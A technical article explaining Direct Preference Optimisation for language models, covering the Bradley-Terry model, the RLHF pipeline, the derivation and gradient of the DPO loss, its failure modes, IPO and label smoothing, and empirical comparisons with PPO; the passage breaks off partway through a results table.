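# Direct Preference Optimisation and the Manual Weighting of Preference Data

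## Preference data and the training method that DPO replaced

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. For each prompt, the training data contain two answers and a record of which one a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT. The comparisons usually come from several datasets, such as one on coding and another on safety, and whoever runs the training has to decide how much each dataset counts. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that DPO gives every pair equal weight. A dataset with ten times as many pairs therefore supplies ten times as many terms of the loss. Lambert also considers the choice of algorithm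 far less important than the initial model and the data. Practitioners set the mixture by hand, and the result is the baseline that any automatic weighting method has to beat.

### The probability of an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

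$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of T tokens, and y with the subscript "<t" means the tokens before position t. The symbol π denotes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. In this literature, the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers.

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is their product, 0.1. Real answers have hundreds of tokens, and the product soon becomes too small to handle. For 200 tokens at 0.5 each, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

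$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The three-token answer now scores −2.3 and the 200-token answer about −139. Each further token adds a term that is at most zero, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. DPO uses these sums without dividing them by length.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of answers chosen as examples for the model to copy. It uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative log-probability of each next token, but developers exclude the prompt tokens so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. After SFT, it replies that the capital is Paris.

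SFT has no way to mark an answer as worse than another, because every example in its data is one to imitate. Good examples are also expensive, and Rafailov and colleagues observe that judgments of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a user asks how to undo the last Git commit but keep the changes. One answer recommends `git reset --soft HEAD~1` and explains that the edits will stay in place. Another recommends `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which deletes the edits from the working directory. A judge prefers the first. The prompt and the two answers form a preference pair, with the first answer chosen and the second rejected. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the pair as a triplet (x, y_w, y_l), with w for winning and l for losing.

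The triplet records only which answer was preferred, not how much worse the other one was. The rejected answer here would make somebody lose an afternoon's work, but the training code would receive the same label if that answer merely contained a clumsy sentence.

Judges also disagree. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, found that their trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A method that learns from such data needs a model of noisy choice, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of an answer winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is written as the exponential of a reward r, which can be any number, the formula becomes

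$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 1/1.368, or about 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Put another way, the reward difference is the log of the odds that the judge picks the first answer.

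The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 4 and 3 predict the same choices as rewards of 104 and 103, and adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predictions. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

The 72.6% agreement rate measures how often two labelers agree, whereas the 73% that goes with a reward difference of 1 is the chance that one labeler picks the better answer. Two labelers agree if both pick the better answer or both pick the worse one. If all pairs were equally hard and the labelers chose independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% would correspond to an 84% chance of picking the better answer, and so to a reward difference of about 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and labelers differ in what they want. The differences between labelers are the model's greatest weakness,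 because it assigns each answer one reward for everybody. Liu and colleagues warn that assuming uniform preferences can tilt a model towards the majority of its annotators and make it neglect minority views.

### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT is the standard example of the pipeline that DPO was designed to simplify. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers to about 13,000 prompts. The team trained for 16 passes over the data. Loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass, but further passes improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. The probability a model assigns to example answers is evidently a poor guide to how much people like what it writes.

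For the second stage, the reward model, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team took an SFT model, replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number, and trained it to make the Bradley-Terry model fit the labelers' choices, with this loss for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

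The subscript φ stands for the parameters of the reward model. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers receive equal rewards, 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking share answers and are strongly correlated. They instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged the loss over them. They report that this prevented overfitting and saved computation, but it also stops a prompt from gaining influence just because labelers ranked more answers to it.

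The reward model was useful but far from perfect. In a cross-validation experiment, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Its accuracy probably could not have been much higher, given how often the labelers disagreed.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no further human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, but many small updates can still add up, and a policy optimised against the score for long enough will produce answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for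 drifting from a frozen copy of the SFT model, known as the reference model.

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it for a prompt, sample answers from the policy, take for each one the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the two models agree on everything. It grows as the policy shifts probability onto answers that the reference model would seldom give. The full objective is

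$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the average reward of the policy's own answers to prompts in the dataset 𝒟, minus β times the policy's distance from the reference model.

The coefficient β sets how much the penalty for drifting from the reference model counts against the reward. If an answer is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty is β times the log of 4, which is about 0.14 when β is 0.1 and 1.39 when β is 1. One extra point of reward would outweigh the first penalty but not the second. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less free to increase the reward.

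According to *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on simpler reinforcement learning algorithms for preference training, optimising the reward without the penalty makes the model's text less coherent. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a few high-reward answers.

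The pipeline produced better assistants. Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and when the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI greatly reduced these drops by mixing pretraining updates into the PPO updates, with a separate coefficient to set the strength of the pretraining updates.

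### What the pipeline costs

PPO needs four models at once. Training updates the policy and a critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The reference model and the reward model stay frozen but have to run on every answer. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) could fit all four on its cluster only by loading one full model and representing the other three as small sets of additional weights attached to it. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), which counts the same four models as a minimum, left PPO with full fine-tuning out of its experiments because of the "extreme cost".

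PPO also needs more computation than SFT, in addition to more memory. SFT uses existing answers, whose tokens the model can process in parallel, whereas in PPO the policy must first generate each answer one token at a time. It must also generate new answers throughout the run because the old ones no longer reflect its current behaviour. As Srivastava and Aggarwal note in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), replacing human judges with AI systems lowers the cost of annotation but does not reduce the computational complexity of the standard pipeline.

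RLHF training can also be unstable. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* cites two earlier teams whose models gradually deteriorated late in PPO training. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for its largest policy, partly because training them at 175 billion could be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues attribute some of the instability to the high variance of the gradient. They argue that a learned critic can reduce the variance but may itself be hard to train. DPO keeps the KL-penalised objective but fits the policy directly to a fixed set of preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model, critic or sampling during training.

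### On-policy and off-policy data

The answers in that fixed set may not come from the model being trained, an issue that PPO largely avoids. Data are on-policy if the answers come from that model and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means that the answers come from the exact current state of the model, but people who work on preference tuning also use the term for answers from the same version of the model, such as the SFT checkpoint before any preference training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term for pairs from the current policy or a recent checkpoint of it.

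*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the original RLHF online because it trains on samples from the current policy, and DPO offline because its samples are fixed. This distinction overlaps with the one between on-policy and off-policy data, but they are not the same. A developer who samples pairs from the SFT model, has judges label them and then runs DPO is working offline with data that are on-policy in the loose sense, though they become less so with every update. RLHF is not purely online, since most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from SFT models and only some came from policies already trained with PPO.

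*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI judge rates answers from various models. For each prompt, it tested whether the model about to be trained assigned higher probability to the two answers in the dataset or to two answers of its own. For every starting model in the study, the model's own answers were more probable. An off-policy pair therefore tends to carry information about answers that the model was less likely to give. The paper's title suggests that how much this harms DPO has no simple answer.

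Fully online versions of DPO need a human or automatic judge throughout training, which brings back some of the overhead that DPO was meant to remove. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise, which is to generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training starts or resumes and mix it with existing off-policy datasets. Somebody then has to choose the batch's share of the mixture, as with any other source.

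## How the DPO loss is derived and what its gradient does

RLHF and DPO share the KL-penalised objective. PPO approaches the objective's maximum gradually, by sampling answers and scoring them. DPO instead uses a formula for the maximum, which Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work on reinforcement learning. They solved the formula for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model, which gave them a loss that depends only on the log-probabilities of the two answers in a preference pair.

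### The policy that maximises the objective

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so the whole objective is one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

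$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference probability of an answer times an exponential of its reward. These products do not generally add up to 1 over all answers, but dividing each by their sum produces a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

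The sum Z(x) is called the partition function. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so we only need to minimise the divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the prompt has just three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.5 by e, leaves 0.3 alone and divides 0.2 by e. The products are 1.359, 0.3 and 0.074, and their sum, Z, is 1.733. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. Other values of β give very different policies:

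| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0) | C (reward −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.535 | 0.290 | 0.175 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁹ |

With β = 1, a policy that always answered A would get the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, and so score 0.31. The reference model has no penalty and scores 0.30. The optimal policy scores 0.55 because it gets most of the available reward with a much smaller penalty.

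The formula is hard to apply directly to a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

### From the optimal policy to the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

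In the example with β = 1, log Z is 0.55. The log-ratio for A is log(0.784/0.5), or 0.45, and adding 0.55 recovers its reward of 1. For B, the log-ratio is −0.55, so its reward is 0.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_1-u_2)\big),\qquad u_i=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

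For A and B, 0.45 minus −0.55 gives the correct reward difference of 1, and nobody has had to compute Z. The last step is to put the policy being trained, π with parameters θ, in the place of π*, and to look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss is the average negative log-probability of those choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\bigg(\beta\bigg[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\bigg]\bigg)$$

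The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from RLHF with a different reward. It replaces the separate network's score with an implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of the answer to the reference model's. The expression inside σ, called the margin, is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, so reward functions that differ only in this way can be treated as equivalent. Each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one implicit reward, the one whose partition function equals 1. In the example, it assigns 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55 to the three answers, which are the original rewards minus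 0.55. The partition function also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several answers, so DPO can train on a whole ranking without splitting it into pairs.

### The gradient and a worked pair

Write m for the margin of one pair. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities change with θ. The gradient for the pair is

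$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Each gradient descent step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, both with strength βσ(−m).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −52. After some training, the policy gives them −48 and −55. The implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 for the rejected one. The margin is therefore 0.5. The predicted chance that a judge picks the chosen answer is σ(0.5), or 62%. The loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474, and the gradient weight σ(−0.5) is 0.378. At the start of training the policy was identical to the reference model, so the margin was 0, the loss 0.693 and the weight 0.5.

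Although the predicted preference is only 62%, the policy has changed considerably. The chosen answer is now 7.4 times as likely as it was and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, so the ratio of their probabilities has risen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. For a predicted preference of 90%, the factor would be 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. Even that is a small change per token when spread over answers of several hundred tokens.

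The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-probabilities of −53 and −60 would also give a margin of 0.5, so the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The gradient therefore depends most on pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order, and very little on those it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight and found that it could cause the language model to degenerate.

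The gradient weight also changes how much each dataset in a mixture influences training. DPO gives every pair the same coefficient in the loss, but a pair with a margin of 3 has a gradient weight of about 0.05, while a pair with a margin near 0 has a weight of about 0.5. If two sources have equal shares and their gradients are otherwise similar in size, the one with margins near 0 may have about ten times the influence on the next update. Difficult and mislabelled pairs both keep a high weight. The shares a developer sets by hand determine only part of each source's influence, and the rest changes during the run.

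### What equivalence with RLHF requires

DPO is equivalent to RLHF in the sense that both methods would reach the same policy under ideal conditions. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) state as a proposition that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF objective and the DPO loss averaged over the full population of comparisons have the same optimal policy. A real training run reaches that policy only if the language model can also represent it, the data cover the relevant answers, and training minimises the loss.

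Bradley-Terry fails whenever a single reward per answer cannot account for the judges' choices. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each reward difference is then 1, so the difference between A and C should be 2, and judges should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, their order of preference is consistent but no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. Which predictions are most wrong then depends on how often each pair is compared. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best fit predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. If comparisons of A with C are ten times as common as each of the others, it predicts 63%, 63% and 74%.

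Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure by adding the log-odds of preferring A over B, B over C, and C over A. Under Bradley-Terry this sum is always zero, but here it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They prove that a larger network cannot remove the extra loss caused by a non-zero sum, provided that the scores and the preference probabilities stay within fixed bounds. They also prove that accuracy, meaning how often the policy shifts probability towards the preferred answer of a pair, falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the extra loss. In the example with equal counts, the extra loss is about 0.011, which allows a shortfall of up to 15 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because the fitted rewards still rank all three answers correctly. A failure of Bradley-Terry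 can therefore distort the strength of preferences without reversing any of them. Wills and colleagues leave estimating these sums from real data to future work, so developers have no ready test for the problem.

RLHF has the same weakness, since its reward model also assigns one number to each answer. Azar and colleagues note that the two methods have the same optimal policy not only when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds but more generally, so both may well go wrong in the same way when it fails.

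A limited policy is a more serious problem for the equivalence because it affects the two methods differently. The derivation assumed that the policy could be any distribution over answers. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, and changing a parameter to suit one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then selects, from the rewards the policy can express, those whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones. Each comparison counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. An estimator is misspecified if the truth lies outside the set of models it can choose from, and its result can then depend heavily on how the data were sampled.

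Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each answer a probability of one third, for an average reward of 2. Suppose β is 2 and almost all the pairs compare the first answer with the third. The first is better by 1, and DPO fits this difference by setting θ to 0.5. The probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The second answer, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward falls to 1.88. If almost all the pairs compare the first answer with the second instead, DPO sets θ to −0.25 and the average reward rises to 2.09.

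Both runs have unlimited data, correct Bradley-Terry labels and perfect optimisation, and differ only in how often each comparison appears. RLHF with an accurate reward model would increase the average reward in either case, since it optimises the policy directly against the rewards. According to Gopalan and colleagues, two-stage RLHF can never reduce the average reward if the reward model is accurate. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also identifies a strong reward model with a weak policy as a case where the two methods can produce different results. For anyone mixing preference datasets, DPO's dependence on comparison frequency is the most important of the failures, because the mixture can determine whether training makes a policy better or worse.

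An example with one parameter cannot show how often this happens in large models. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every answer in the training data. A penalty confines these numbers to directions that would not change the RLHF solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The original model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. AuxDPO also beat DPO on two smaller models. These gains fit the theory but do not prove it, since the extra numbers could also help by fitting noise in the labels.

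Coverage matters because the DPO loss depends only on answers in the dataset. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities of answers A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the data only compare A with B and β = 1, the loss is at its minimum whenever A is 4.5 times as likely as B. The intended policy of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04 satisfies this, but so does a policy that gives A 0.08, B 0.02 and C, the worst answer, 0.90. In RLHF, such a policy would soon produce C during training, and the reward model and the KL penalty would both discourage it.

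In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe a theorem by Song and colleagues. To guarantee reaching the optimal policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover the answers of every policy the training could produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage of only the optimal policy's answers. DPO can still fail with wide coverage, as it does in a one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues where the reference model gives every answer a probability of one third.

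Even when the other conditions hold, the equivalence applies only at the optimal solution. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward throughout training. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution, so the loss doesn't hold intermediate policies to it. Developers usually stop a run after a fixed number of passes over the data, and the policy they keep may be well short of the optimal policy in the formula, or may differ considerably from it on answers outside the data.

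### When one answer always wins

Azar and colleagues object that the optimum itself can be bad. If judges always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match that preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect.

Small samples make this common. If 80% of judges prefer an answer, the correct margin is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, but three judges will all pick that answer 51% of the time. In a dataset with one judgment per pair, every observed preference is 100%, so the loss on each pair taken alone keeps falling as the margin grows. A language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so conflicting judgments on similar answers hold the margins down, but the loss does not guarantee that there will be enough such conflicts.

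The same objection applies to RLHF in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit and give finite rewards even to answers that always win. With finite rewards, β can still keep the policy close to the reference model during reinforcement learning. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

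Their solution, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), uses a different objective. Under Bradley-Terry, RLHF in effect maximises the average log-odds that the policy's answers beat answers from the policy that generated the data. In log-odds, an improvement from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as one from 50% to 73%. IPO instead maximises the average probability of winning, with the same KL penalty. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the gain from moving away from the reference model is limited.

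To turn this into a loss, write h for the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that the margin is βh. Azar and colleagues fit h to a target of 1/β when the first answer of a pair won and 0 when it lost. Counting each pair in both orders gives (h − 1/β)² + h², which is smallest halfway between the two targets, at h = 1/(2β). Multiplying by β turns this into a target of ½ for the margin, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the IPO loss in that form:

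$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

The worked pair has a margin of exactly 0.5. Its IPO loss is zero, so IPO would not change the margin, whereas DPO would keep widening it with a weight of 0.378. If the margin rose above 0.5, IPO would lower it. Suppose a prompt has two answers, equally likely under the reference model, and one always wins. IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 62% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% in both cases.

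Azar and colleagues tested IPO on simple bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions, and found the expected difference from DPO. Results on language models are mixed. Gopalan and colleagues found that IPO scored 31.7% on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, against 27.1% for DPO. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on part of RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models, and evaluated it on the rest, DPO improved accuracy by 77% over the original model and IPO by 70%.

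A developer can also keep the DPO loss and limit the margins, for example by stopping training early, which Azar and colleagues accept curbs the overfitting. The margins then stay finite because training ends, so how far the policy moves depends on the number of steps and the learning rate as well as β.

Label smoothing changes the labels instead. It treats each one as wrong with a small probability ε, which gives this loss for a pair with margin m:

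$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Wills and colleagues prove that the logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference. With ε = 0.1, a pair that always has the same winner counts as a 90% preference, and its best margin is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The gradient weight of the worked pair drops from 0.378 to 0.278. For a pair fitted on its own, the three losses are lowest at these margins:

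| Judges who prefer the answer | DPO | DPO with ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.49 |
| 100% | unbounded | 2.20 | 0.50 |

Smoothing keeps the margins finite and changes weak preferences relatively little, but the developer has to choose ε. Using a single value for a mixed dataset assumes that labels are equally reliable in every source, which is unlikely if one source is code checked by automatic tests and another is opinions about tone.

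## When to use DPO and when to use reinforcement learning

Real training runs only partly meet the conditions under which DPO and RLHF are equivalent, so only experiments can show which works better. The first experiments, in 2023, favoured DPO. Comparisons in 2024 mostly favoured PPO, though often by a small margin. Some developers now run DPO first, then reinforcement learning.

### The original experiments

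Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, the policy had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so the team could measure each method's reward at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 runs of the various methods, DPO obtained the most reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. Errors in a learned reward model cannot explain that result, so PPO must have been worse at optimising the objective it shares with DPO.

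The summarisation task used Reddit posts, human preferences from an earlier project and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

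People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told to judge both coverage of the important points and conciseness, but 47% when told to judge only coverage. Because changing the judge's instructions reversed the winner, a four-point gap on the main test is weak evidence for either method.

The dialogue task compared DPO with PPO only indirectly. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 dialogues. Their only PPO model was one published by other developers, and they could not get it to outperform the untuned Pythia model. They used "best of 128" as a rough substitute for PPO. This method samples 128 answers to each prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did as well or better with a tiny fraction of the computation per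 answer, but nobody had run a well-tuned PPO on the task.

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the Tülu 2 models, soon showed that DPO training stayed stable on a 70-billion-parameter model. DPO greatly improved the model's scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests. It also made answers longer and significantly lowered scores on a multilingual test.

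### Answers that the data do not contain

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO has a flaw that PPO avoids. They prove that any policy that is optimal for a reward model fitted to the preference data also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimise the DPO loss without being optimal for any such reward model. In theory, DPO can therefore make every mistake that RLHF makes, as well as others that RLHF does not.

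Their example is a more extreme version of the coverage problem described earlier. The reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero. The data contain one comparison, which the first answer wins. If the policy gives the first answer probability a and the second b, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches its minimum whenever b is zero, so a policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimises it. This policy cannot be the RLHF optimum, because an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero.

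The theorem describes which policies minimise the loss, but training might never reach the bad ones. Training starts from the reference model, and a real language model gives every answer some probability. Xu and colleagues therefore tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts, eight answers and simple neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of the answers missing from the data, but PPO sampled its own answers during training, and the KL penalty kept the overrated ones rare.

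They found a much larger effect in SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. After SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, 41.6% of Llama-2-7B's answers were safe. DPO raised the figure to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor result to the mismatch between the model's own answers and those in the dataset. Extra SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers brought DPO up to 71.8%, which supports their explanation.

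Data selection also mattered. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised the safety rate to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it further, to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. Helpfulness fell because the team had labelled the more helpful answer as preferred only when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one, so the second filter removed every pair that rewarded helpfulness.

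### How large the difference is with the same data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the most careful comparison. They started both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and used the same labelled pairs, at most 60,908 from each dataset. PPO's reward model trained on those pairs, and its prompts came from the same dataset. The team then scored the models on 11 benchmarks. The table gives the average scores, along with PPO's advantage over DPO in two categories:

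| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | PPO advantage in coding | PPO advantage in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 |
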